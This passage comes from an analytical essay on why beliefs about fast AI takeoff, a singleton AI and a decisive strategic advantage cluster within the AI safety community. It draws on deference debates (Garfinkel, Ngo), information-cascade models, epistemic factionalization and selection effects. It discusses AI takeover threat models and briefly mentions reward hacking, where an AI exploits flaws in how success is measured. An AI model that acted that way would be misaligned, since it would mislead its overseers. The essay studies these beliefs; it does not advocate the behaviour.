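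*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography that found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, which freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

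This evidence is consistent with a shared source but doesn't establish one. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community develops and maintains itself, not when or why a given member came to expect foom. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, and without a comparison we can't tell whether AI safety researchers rely on jargon and reputation more than string theorists do.

The study was also written from a critical point of view. It appeared in a special issue whose contributors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, criticized the influence of a few rich industrialists over what computer scientists can say about AI. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the community sustains itself by constantly renewing its sense of urgency. Her observations may still be accurate, but a sympathetic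 observer might have described the same forums as places where people check each other's reasoning.

People can also belong to this community without holding the cluster of beliefs. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's origin to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. One of the five problems in that paper is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. A researcher could work on reward hacking without expecting a foom or a singleton.

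People inside the community have worried about deference too. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) reported often meeting people deeply involved in effective altruism who still relied on others' judgement to choose a cause or career. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that effective altruists may just be more open about deferring than law students or other groups he had known. He also said that people at MIRI deferred less than almost anyone in the movement.

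Another commenter described a researcher at an isolated institute who thinks hard and originally but gets 80% of his outside input from colleagues in the same building. Kokotajlo answered that this was a filter bubble and had nothing to do with deference. He was right that "deference" is the wrong word, but a group of such researchers could still end up with the same three beliefs because they had all heard the same arguments from a shared source, even if none of them took a conclusion on trust.

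### When separate beliefs line up

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, gives a general reason to be suspicious of clusters of beliefs. He considers nine political claims, on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage, where a view on one doesn't seem to commit a person to any view on the others. But in a survey of 406 Americans, people who thought illegal immigration was a serious problem tended to oppose gun control, and a single left-right factor accounted for 44% of the variation in all nine answers.

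Joshi asks a committed partisan to explain the other side's views. If the partisan is right about all nine issues, her opponents are wrong about all nine. Ignorance can't explain that, because people who guess on yes-or-no questions get about half right. Something would have to steer her opponents away from the truth on abortion, policing and wages alike, and it's hard to think of a realistic psychological mechanism that would. Joshi finds it more plausible that people on both sides hold their views for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as their social circles and the news they follow, so the partisan should become less confident in hers.

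The argument is much weaker with only three questions. Someone who guesses will get nine yes-or-no questions all wrong about once in 512 tries, but three all wrong once in eight. A believer in the cluster therefore needs little explanation for how a sceptic could be wrong on all three.

She can also deny that the three beliefs are separate. Joshi allows for this, using the example of an engineer who designs a moon lander using 2.62 metres per second squared for the moon's gravity, when the true figure is 1.62. The engineer will get many calculations wrong because of that one mistake. Joshi writes that if a single principle underlies every position in a cluster, the clustering raises no special problem, and he exempts libertarians and Marxists for this reason. Someone who derives foom, a singleton and a decisive strike from the unified view of intelligence could claim the same exemption.

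Accepting the unified view may not lead someone to every belief in the cluster. Joshi considers whether concern for the worst-off could unite left-wing views on wages, immigration and affirmative action. He answers that people who share this concern can still disagree about whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, and so reach opposite policies. Similarly, two people can accept the whole unified view and still disagree about how fast rivals copy improvements, or whether governments can prepare their defences in time. If nearly everyone who accepts the view also gives the same answers to these practical questions, the view alone doesn't explain why.

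Copying and defences hardly matter in Yudkowsky's extreme case, a takeoff that lasts five seconds, but they matter a great deal if it lasts months, as many people expect. Someone who expects the slower takeoff and holds the other two beliefs without having thought about rivals or governments is most likely to have adopted the beliefs together from other people.

Brian Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, thinks that Joshi draws the opposite of the right conclusion. In his model, some people follow a randomly chosen opinion leader and copy all of that leader's answers. Everyone else thinks independently and has a better than even chance of being right on each question. Suppose that 1,000 independent thinkers each have a 60% chance of being right on each of three questions. About 216 will get all three right, and 64 will get all three wrong. For each question, about 144 will get only that one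 wrong. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, and any other clusters come from people copying leaders. In this model, a person who finds herself in a cluster should become more confident that she is right about everything.

The model is a useful warning against treating every cluster as a sign of groupthink. But it depends on people being better than chance on every question, which is hard to assume about an event with no precedent. If independent thinkers have only a 40% chance of being right on each question, perhaps because they all find the same bad analogy convincing, the largest group is the 216 who get everything wrong. And if believers and sceptics both form clusters, the model implies that one group is following a leader but doesn't show which.

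### Garfinkel on deference to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published the LessWrong essay usually called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity had so little chance of surviving AI that people should aim to die with dignity by improving the odds however slightly. The essay caused a strong reaction. Garfinkel, who had studied the early history of the field, later pointed out that it contained few substantial arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. He took this as evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people apart from the reasons he gives for them.

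This is suggestive, but nobody counted how many readers changed their estimates. Some may have reacted to the tone, or to the news that Yudkowsky had nearly given up hope after thinking about the problem for twenty years. Garfinkel agreed that newcomers should take into account the views of someone with that much experience, but he objected that they gave Yudkowsky's views more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject. He noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against too much of it.

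In his post, Garfinkel argued that the early case for a fast takeoff did not justify much confidence. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described his typical scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion. He supported this partly by observing that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind might be fairly simple. Garfinkel accepted that a short program might be enough for human-level ability, but running or training it could still take an enormous amount of computing power, far more than a small team could fit in a basement. He thought that AI progress by 2022 had depended so heavily on computing power and data that Yudkowsky's prediction looked likely to fail.

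He also described how early authors often argued first for a fast takeoff, then inferred that one AI would have an opportunity for a decisive strategic advantage, and built the rest of their case on that. Readers would therefore have learned the beliefs together, along with a reason for connecting them. This helps explain why the cluster was so easy to pass on, but it also makes the influence of a shared source hard to distinguish from that of a shared view, because the founding texts supplied both.

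The post is best known for its account of Yudkowsky's track record. In 1999 he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the nanotechnology essay, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still thought the examples relevant, because they too were confident predictions of near-term disaster from a new technology.

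A poor record is a reason to defer less to someone. It doesn't show that anyone did defer, so we can't use these examples to determine where the cluster of beliefs came from. The reaction to "Death with Dignity" is better evidence of its origin.

Garfinkel later listed several things he would change. He thought he should have either defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or dropped it, because he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's long experience and original ideas. He also said he should have explained that he chose the examples that first came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He had treated Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI behaviour from the mathematics of rational choice, as a mistake, but commenters had shown him a more favourable reading. He clarified that he was claiming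 that great confidence in fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, not that there was a consensus against it. He still held that direct and indirect deference to Yudkowsky had influenced many people.

### Ngo's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly to the post. He thought few people had reasoned as well as Yudkowsky about such a hard subject. He argued that most people who have never made a big mistake about AI have never made a big claim about it either, so anyone who breaks new ground should be expected to have a mixed record. Ngo also thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that exact probabilities matter much less. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that people should correct for this, but he thought most effective altruists should give Yudkowsky's views more weight than they did.

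Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually good at producing ideas without being as good at estimating their probability. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then work to prevent engineered pandemics can save humanity in only one case out of 10,000, and a funder should nearly ignore it. If the chance is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value.

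Garfinkel and Shah have the stronger argument on this point. The first person to think of a risk has shown imagination, but may also be willing to believe things before there is good evidence for them. But Ngo is right that a list of failed predictions would make almost any pioneer look bad.

Ngo recommends deferring to coherent worldviews instead of choosing whom to trust question by question, because answers from different people may not fit together. This may well be sensible, but a newcomer who follows the advice will take the beliefs about foom, the singleton and the decisive strike as a set from the same person. If many people defer in this way, the three beliefs will correlate among them even if none of them could explain the connection.

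Ngo also claimed that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was much better evidence about him than anything in Garfinkel's post. That would be true if people had examined his arguments and would not have moved if the arguments were bad. But people who moved because they admired him, or because their friends had moved, would have done so even if his arguments were bad. Garfinkel had just suggested that deference was causing some of the movement, so Ngo has to show that something else caused it before he can use it as an answer.

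Some individual cases are more convincing. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed the Singularity Institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that its case for its own work seemed "both wrong and poorly argued". He later came to take AI risk seriously and published an analysis of why he had been dismissive. He had studied the arguments and rejected them in public, so admiration is an unlikely explanation for the change. His change of mind is therefore stronger evidence of shared reasoning than the agreement of a student who accepted the arguments from the start. But he went on to lead Open Philanthropy, whose grants made it much easier to build a career on AI risk, and this gave people who changed their minds after him an incentive he hadn't had.

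As the community came to agree with Yudkowsky that AI is dangerous, many people in the field became less convinced of a sudden takeoff, the central premise of the early arguments. Garfinkel attributes this partly to new arguments for a slower takeoff, although commenters disputed how far opinion had shifted. Followers who simply copied Yudkowsky would not have dropped that premise while he still defended it. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview only a 15 or 20% chance of being right. Anyone who counts the community's agreement about danger as evidence for Yudkowsky should also count its growing doubt about a sudden takeoff against him.

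## How copying and selective trust can tie separate beliefs together

People can copy each other without admiring anyone. A group of careful people who all want the right answer can settle on a wrong one after only two have chosen, because each later person does better by following the others than by trusting her own evidence. Economists have worked out how this happens on a single question, but for three beliefs to come together, something more is needed, such as a leader whom people follow on every question or mistrust of anyone who disagrees about something else.

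### How two people can decide for everyone

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model of an information cascade in 1992. It applies, for example, to farmers who decide one after another whether to plant a new seed that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each farmer has tested the seed on a small patch of her own, and the test is right 70% of the time. She can see what earlier farmers chose, but not their test results.

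Ann chooses first and knows only how her own patch did, so she plants the seed if it did well. Bob can work out her result from her choice. If his result matches hers, he does what she did. If it differs, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ann and Bob both plant. Carol knows that Ann's patch did well and that Bob's probably did too, though he may have had a bad result and tossed a coin. Given their choices, the chance that the seed is good is about 75%. If Carol's own patch did badly, the chance drops to 57%, still better than even, so she plants. She would also have planted after a good result, so Dan learns nothing about her patch from her choice. He and every farmer after him are in the same position she was, so a thousand farmers may plant the seed because of two patches, one of which may have failed.

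If Ann and Bob choose differently, their results must have disagreed, and Carol decides as if she were first.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from these rules. Let *p* be the chance that a patch gives the right answer. Ann and Bob both choose wrongly if Ann's result is wrong and Bob's is either wrong too, or right but overruled by the coin. The probability of this is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p* + *p*/2) = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2

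Their results disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and half the time the coin then sends Bob against Ann, so they choose differently with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The process then starts again, with the same chance *W* of ending in a wrong cascade. So

*W* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)*W*

which gives

*W* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

When *p* is 0.7, a cascade has started after two farmers in 79% of cases and after four in 96%. About 25% of cascades are wrong, while Ann alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching one another helps the farmers very little. If 25 of them had shared their results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

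*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of work on the model and shows that a cascade always adds less than half as much accuracy as open sharing would, however good the private evidence is. The people in the example are acting sensibly. Carol is more likely to be right if she copies, but the people after her are worse off because they never learn how her patch did.

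A slightly better informed leader can make the outcome worse. If everyone knows that Ann's patch is right 71% of the time, Bob follows her when they disagree instead of tossing a coin. Everybody else follows her too, and the error rate rises from 25% to 29%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from copying the senior ones.

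Effort has a similar effect. If planting a trial patch takes any effort, Bob won't do it, because a bad result could at most cancel Ann's good one. No one after him will plant one either.

Both conditions probably held for many early readers of the founding texts. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had thought about AI takeover for longer than nearly anyone else, and forming an independent view of the subject takes a long time.

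### Why a cascade breaks easily, and when it doesn't

The thousandth farmer in a cascade has seen 999 people plant the seed, but if she understands how they decided, she is only 75% sure that it is good. If a research station then publishes a bad result from one ordinary patch, her confidence falls to 57%. If her own patch also did badly, it falls to 36%, and she refuses to plant. That single published result is enough to make farmers use their own evidence again, so later ones can learn from their choices.

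A few people who rely on their own evidence can also correct a wrong cascade. In *How Fragile Are Information Cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2020) studied a group in which people occasionally ignore everyone else and act only on their own evidence. These people go against a wrong cascade more often than a right one, and those who come later can notice this without knowing who acted independently, so the group eventually learns the truth. The share of such people can shrink as the group grows, but their total number has to keep rising slowly. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the formula for the best rate gives the thousandth person about a 2.4% chance of ignoring the others.

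This gives some reason to doubt that a simple cascade could have lasted for decades in the AI safety community, whose members could always read Hanson's objections.

But a cascade is fragile only if people realize how little evidence it contains. A farmer who thinks each of her neighbours decided independently will treat ten plantings as ten good patches, and she will be 99.98% sure the seed is good when the correct figure is still 75%. One bad result from a research station will hardly lower her confidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe several models in which people make this error, which they call correlation neglect. In these models, people can become more and more confident in a wrong answer because they count each new copier as further evidence.

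A copied belief can survive contrary evidence, because the believers may have counted the same evidence many times.

### When people publish their reasons

The main objection to using the model here is that the farmers see only choices, whereas AI safety researchers write long posts and books explaining their beliefs. A reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, gets hundreds of pages of argument along with his conclusion. If every farmer could see every earlier patch, the group would converge on the truth.

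But people rarely pass on everything they have heard. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which each person sees all the earlier choices and the private evidence of the person just before her. Wrong cascades still form and can last forever. In their version, people who are torn between two choices follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, about 16% of cascades are wrong when people see only choices and about 9% are wrong when each person also sees her predecessor's evidence, so passing on one reason prevents fewer than half of the mistakes.

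In another version, anyone can make a small effort to ask an earlier person what she really believes, including everything she has learned from others. Eventually earlier people's choices become informative enough that asking isn't worth the effort, so people copy them without asking. Reading takes effort too, so a newcomer who sees that forty researchers she respects all expect foom may reasonably skip the book in which one of them argues for it.

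How people state their opinions also matters. After Ann and Bob have planted, Carol will be 57% sure that the seed is good if her patch failed and 88% sure if it did well. If she only says "it's probably good", Dan can't tell how her patch did, but he can work it out if she gives him the number. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the term *belief cascade* for a run of people whose stated opinions no longer depend on their private evidence. They show that one can start when people report only which answer they think more likely. Many AI forecasters give probabilities, which should help. But a listener can work out a forecaster's evidence from "30%" only if they know how much of that number came from the forecaster's own thinking.

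A more basic difference between the farmers and the researchers is that every farmer has a patch. A cascade does harm by hiding evidence that people already have, and most people with an opinion about AI takeover may have little evidence of their own. They have read the same few arguments, so if a hundred readers of one book publish all their reasons, they may publish the same reasons a hundred times. Some people do have something to add, such as an engineer who has watched attempts to automate her own research, or an economist who knows how quickly firms copy each other. A cascade would do the most damage if it led these people to keep quiet.

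### From one question to three

A cascade explains why people agree on one question, but not why their answers to different questions are correlated. If everyone in a community copies everyone else about foom, they will all give the same answer, and answers that don't vary can't correlate with answers to other questions. A survey could find a correlation only by comparing the community with outsiders.

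Separate cascades would also rarely produce this combination of beliefs by mistake. Suppose that foom, the singleton and the decisive strike are all false, that the evidence on each question is separate and right 70% of the time, and that a community settles each question in its own cascade. The community would adopt all three beliefs only about 1.5% of the time.

The simplest way for beliefs on the three questions to become linked is for people to copy the same leader on all of them, as in Hedden's model. Economists who study social networks call a small group a "royal family" if everyone watches its members and they watch few people in return. If the royal family gets something wrong, the whole population can adopt the error, even if people collectively had enough evidence to find the right answer.

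However, beliefs can also become bundled in a group where nobody has special influence.

### Factions that form from mistrust

In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, the philosophers Weatherall and O'Connor start from a puzzle much like Converse's. Americans who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership is fairly safe. Many of the same people think that legal marijuana would be too dangerous, so a libertarian outlook might explain the first two beliefs but not all three. Weatherall and O'Connor built a computer model to find out whether beliefs could become correlated like this without any underlying outlook connecting them.

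In the model, doctors choose between two pills. Pill A works half the time. Pill B is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think B is probably better prescribe it to several patients each round and tell everyone the results. The others prescribe A and learn nothing new from it. If all the doctors trust all the results, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth.

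Weatherall and O’Connor then gave each doctor two unrelated questions of this kind, and made her trust in a colleague depend on how far apart they were on both. Let *H* be the hypothesis that pill B is better and *E* the result that a colleague reports. P is a probability before the report and P′ a probability after it. The doctor updates by a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization, which is for evidence that may not be genuine:

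P′(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × P′(*E*) + P(*H* given not-*E*) × P′(not-*E*)

Her confidence that the result is real is

P′(*E*) = 1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − P(*E*))

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *d* is the distance between the two doctors' beliefs, as if each doctor were a point on a map with one question along each side, and *m* is how strongly people mistrust those who disagree.

For example, Maria thinks there is a 40% chance that pill B is better. Tom, who thinks the chance is 60%, reports a good result that Maria had considered 50% likely. Her belief would rise to 60% if she were certain the result was real and fall to 20% if she were certain it wasn't. If *m* is 2 and she compares only their views on this pill, the distance between them is 0.2, she is 80% confident in the report, and her belief rises to 52%. She then starts prescribing B and learns more about it for herself.

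Now suppose they also disagree about a second, unrelated pill, where Maria's belief is 10% and Tom's is 77%. The distance between their beliefs grows to about 0.7, her confidence in his report drops to 30%, and her belief that the first pill is better falls from 40% to 32%. Because they disagree about the second pill, Tom's good result for the first has made her more doubtful of it. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a milder version, in which Maria would ignore him and stay at 40%.

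In both versions, a colleague has no positive influence once the distance reaches 1/*m*, which is 0.5 in this example. Doctors who happen to start close together therefore listen to each other on both questions, and their answers move together.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. In some runs, half the doctors began certain of one answer to the first question and half began certain of the other. In other runs, all the doctors began with random views on every question. Either way, when the group split on both questions, the answers were more strongly correlated than when doctors judged each question separately. Which answers went together varied from run to run. The effect also appeared with three questions, but was usually smaller. More mistrust also led to fewer true beliefs, because doctors who were wrong about a pill ignored the people testing it.

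The doctors' beliefs separated neatly into two opposing bundles only when mistrust was moderate. As *m* rose further, the doctors split into four camps, one for each combination of answers, and knowing a doctor's answer to one question became less useful for predicting the other.

Factions don't last when there is little mistrust. Two doctors who disagree completely on both questions are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If *m* is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, everyone keeps at least a little influence over everyone else, and the whole group eventually agrees. By the same reasoning, the limit is 1 for a single question and about 0.58 for three, so a group that would stay united over one question can split when its members start to judge each other on several. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that extra questions could instead bring people together if they based their trust on the question where they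 agreed most.

The model shows that factions *can* form this way, and Weatherall and O'Connor don't deny that shared causes sometimes matter. The model also fits the AI case imperfectly. A doctor who wrongly thinks pill B is better will find out by prescribing it, but someone who wrongly expects a foom can study the subject for twenty years without getting a result that corrects her. And because the model treats its questions as unrelated, it doesn't explain why belief in foom should go with belief in a singleton any more than with belief in its opposite.

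### Is the mistrust reasonable?

In *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, Zack Davis (2020) rebuilt the model for LessWrong readers with 200 agents, three questions and a simpler rule for mistrust. Some agents reached the truth on all three questions, and the rest formed factions that were each wrong about at least one.

Davis disagreed with Weatherall and O'Connor, who had called the agents' strategy defensible for an individual but harmful when a whole community uses it. He thought it was a mistake even for an individual. Ignoring people with different beliefs makes sense only if those people tend to produce misleading evidence, and in the model everyone is honest.

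That is true of the model but less useful as advice, because real people can't look up who is honest. One reader replied that if people sometimes misreport evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, a group that trusts everyone could end up unanimously wrong, which may be worse than having factions with at least one of them right. Another pointed out that if agents never completely distrusted anyone, enough evidence would eventually bring them all to the truth. This reader also suggested that people who prefer pill A should try B now and then. For AI, that would mean sceptics occasionally working through the case for foom as if it might be right, and believers doing the same for Hanson's case.

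A reader who recommended the post to others on the site doubted that this mechanism is the main reason factions form in real life, and the simulations can't show whether it is. An experiment with real people gives better evidence that unrelated opinions can become bundled by chance, although it relied on party loyalty rather than mistrust of evidence.

### Ten parallel worlds

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. In the simpler one, 2,271 people gave their opinions on up to 20 statements about issues that might become controversial, such as banning cryptocurrencies or using robot lawyers. The team chose statements on which people had few settled views.

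They randomly divided the participants into ten separate "worlds". In two, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, the colour of the text showed which party had so far been more likely to agree with the statement in that world, and each new answer updated the colour for the next person.

The effect on any one person was modest. With no information about others, 51% of answers matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, compared with 62% with the coloured text. But this more than doubled the gap between the parties, and chance largely determined the direction of the gap. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, while in four other worlds the parties took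 the opposite sides.

The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the two worlds without influence, which reflects how much each statement really appealed to each party, correlated at only 0.18 with that later gap.

Bundles of beliefs also formed, and they differed from world to world. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life will be better in a hundred years, but in another they were more likely to think so. Someone who saw only one of the first two worlds might have come up with a plausible theory of why pessimists dislike cryptocurrencies. On average, the correlations between issues in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another.

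The cluster of beliefs about fast AI takeover is probably less arbitrary than the pairings in the experiment. Macy and colleagues deliberately used issues on which people had weak opinions, asked each person to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", and gave no arguments for either side. They also found that a statement's own appeal could push the outcome in one direction, and concluded that luck determines the outcome only if this appeal is weak compared with social influence. People who have worked through an argument from foom to a singleton have a reason to pair the two, while nobody had a similar reason to pair cryptocurrencies with pessimism. The experiment is a better guide to people who joined the AI safety community first and formed opinions about takeover afterwards.

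### The traces each mechanism would leave

These mechanisms predict different patterns of agreement, and none of them predicts quite the same pattern as a shared view of intelligence.

| Mechanism | Beliefs that go together | What changes people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cascade on each question | Any combination, by chance | Modest public evidence, one question at a time |
| One leader followed on every question | Whatever the leader believes, related or not | The leader's change of mind |
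| Mistrust of people who disagree | Any combination, with an opposing camp that holds the reverse | Evidence from someone in the same camp |
| Party-style loyalty to early movers | Different combinations in groups that started separately | A change in what the group seems to believe |
| A shared view of intelligence | Only beliefs that the view supports | An argument against the view or an extra premise |

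A researcher could look for a cascade by asking newcomers for their opinions before they see anyone else's, and again a year later. If the early answers vary widely and the later ones don't, and the newcomers can't name an argument that changed their minds, they have probably stopped using their own judgement. The growing doubt about sudden takeoff that Garfinkel described is harder to interpret, because new arguments would break a fragile cascade but would also change the minds of people who had been reasoning all along.

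People who mistrust an author should find her argument less convincing than the same argument from someone they trust. Suppose two groups of people who expect a fast takeoff and a singleton read the same case for slow takeoff. One group is told that the author also expects a singleton, and the other that she thinks a singleton is absurd. If the second group finds the case much less convincing, its members are judging her evidence about takeoff by her view on singletons. They might have a good reason, since someone who is wrong about singletons may reason badly about takeoff too. The same reaction to her views on something unrelated to AI would be harder to defend.

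Asking about unrelated beliefs in surveys is useful for the same reason. The Extropians discussed both life extension and thinking machines, but the unified view of intelligence has no obvious bearing on whether people should try to live for centuries. If opinions about life extension predict belief in a singleton just as accurately as opinions about foom do, something other than that view explains why people hold these beliefs together.

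Nobody can rerun the history of the AI safety community to see whether the same beliefs would cluster again. The nearest substitute would be to study groups that considered AI takeover without having read Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Luck among the early authors would be a poor explanation for the cluster if these groups also paired foom with a singleton, and a much better one if some of them paired foom with many competing AIs.

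## The case that people and arguments were filtered

People who believe in fast AI takeover may agree with each other because those who doubted the case for it stopped reading about it. The case is long and strange, and someone who thinks it is wrong has little reason to continue. Similarly, nearly everyone at a chess club thinks chess is worth the time because the people who found it dull stopped coming, and no member had to persuade or copy another.

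### Four steps and a lot of departures

The economist Philip Trammell described this process in a blog post about the common complaint that people who doubt an unusual claim haven't engaged with the arguments for it. His examples were the claims that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money and that Sikhism is true. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it weak drop out. The others explain what still bothers them, hear a second round in reply, and decide again whether to go on. In Trammell's model, people start out unbiased, and each person judges an argument to be as strong as it really is, plus or minus a random error that averages zero.

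Suppose that the case for fast takeover has four steps, that 1,000 people hear the first, and that at each step 30% of the listeners reject it and leave. After four steps, 240 people (24%) remain, and all of them accept the whole case. Another 103 heard all four steps but rejected the last one. A survey that included them would still find that 70% of the people who had heard the full case agreed with it. But if all 1,000 had heard every step, and their doubts about each step were unrelated, the same 240 would have accepted the conclusion and 760 would not.

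The people who left also disagree about which step is wrong. Of the 760, 300 object to the first step, 210 to the second, 147 to the third and 103 to the fourth. Since 70% of listeners accept any given step, a believer can truthfully say that each sceptic's objection fails to convince most people who consider it, even though about three-quarters of the audience reject the conclusion.

The case may still be good, and the 30% who leave at each step may have misunderstood it. But if enough people hear a much weaker case, the group that remains can look just the same.

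| | 70% accept each step | 30% accept each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the first step | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Accept the first step | 700 | 9,000 |
| Accept the first two | 490 | 2,700 |
| Accept the first three | 343 | 810 |
| Accept all four | 240 | 243 |

Both groups of about 240 agree completely. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many people left, and nobody records who stopped reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partway through.

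The people who stay will also tend to be too confident. If the random errors Trammell describes follow a bell curve and 70% of listeners accept a step, those who accept it overrate it by about half a standard deviation on average, even though the listeners as a whole judge it correctly. A person who has accepted four steps has probably overrated several of them slightly.

### Arguments that nobody stayed to write

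When sceptics leave, the community loses the arguments they might have written. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), Nuño Sempere gave this as one of his main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of the risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, put the chance of doom at about 10% himself. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments for worry, while no community had worked as hard on the arguments against.

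He quoted a discussion among Samotsvety's members, in which one of them compared the situation to Christian apologetics, the defence of the faith by argument. Apologists can honestly feel that they win their debates, because they have an answer to every common objection and their opponents often haven't heard the best answers. But far more people work full time as apologists than as critics of apologetics, so a fair-minded visitor would get the same impression whether or not the religion was true. Another passage describes how it took a long time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence and longer still to see why they fail, which means that a visitor who lost interest halfway would not have found the flaw.

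In the AI case, the people who leave might include a neuroscientist who doubts that larger networks will produce the relevant abilities, a machine learning engineer who thinks progress is slow, and a policy specialist who expects AI to be safe by default. If asked for their reasons as they left, they would probably give poor answers, and believers would have good replies. Their arguments might be much better after several years of full-time work, but they have left to do something else.

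The comparison is fair but limited, as the forecaster who made it recognised. Defenders of evolution also had a prepared answer to every creationist objection, and they were right. The early supporters of some scientific theories were also right when nearly everyone else rejected them. The forecaster concluded that winning the available arguments isn't enough, and suggested checking whether people move towards a view or away from it as they learn more. The discussion participants' examples of sceptics also suggest how narrow the range of opinion had become. They mentioned Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, who both think AI is a very big deal.

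By 2024, more sceptical writing was available. In June that year, the EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* page, which lists posts on the effective altruist movement's main forum, showed a run of recent additions. One argued that AI systems will not be "fanatical maximisers", and another announced a bet of 10,000 euros that AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2027. The people who wrote these posts were still taking part in the discussion, so we can learn little from them about the people who left.

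Sempere also thought many of the early arguments described a particular imagined machine, such as a far more powerful version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules. Self-improvement, a desire for world domination and very skilful plotting all fit such a machine, but he wasn't sure which of them carry over to systems that learn from data. He accepted that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous, but doubted that one can infer much from this about the systems people will build in the next few decades. If he is right, the three beliefs may have come together because they all described one machine. That would be a version of the shared view explanation in which people shared a picture of a machine rather than a theory of intelligence.

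### Workshops and the Bay Area

Sempere also reported that, in his experience, people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, tended to become more worried about AI. He took this as a sign of social pressure, and suspected that leaders there treated short timelines and high risk as simply the rational view. Sempere, who had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organized until 2019, thought that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether right or wrong. He quoted a CFAR co-founder, who had since left, as saying that its workshops also aimed to make participants afraid of AI risk and perhaps recruit them for work like MIRI's, and that this aim was usually hidden on purpose.

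This evidence comes from one participant and one unhappy former insider. Sempere acknowledged that he was reacting to a worldview he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 and perhaps not fully understood, that an ESPR instructor had told him the camp was trying to fix these problems, and that he didn't necessarily expect his experience to generalize. Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, went to CFAR workshops in 2013 and 2018 and thought neither was dishonest.

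The Bay Area observation is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. People who move there to work on AI may already be growing more worried, and once there they meet researchers who know more than they do. Bensinger suggested that newcomers also change their minds partly because they have escaped pressure not to worry. The idea of AIs overthrowing humanity had always sounded weird to him, and having friends who would discuss it seriously helped him weigh it without dismissing it as science fiction. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask people for their estimates before they decide to move, then follow both those who move and those who stay.

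### Bensinger's replies

Bensinger didn't think the filter mattered much, and he gave several reasons.

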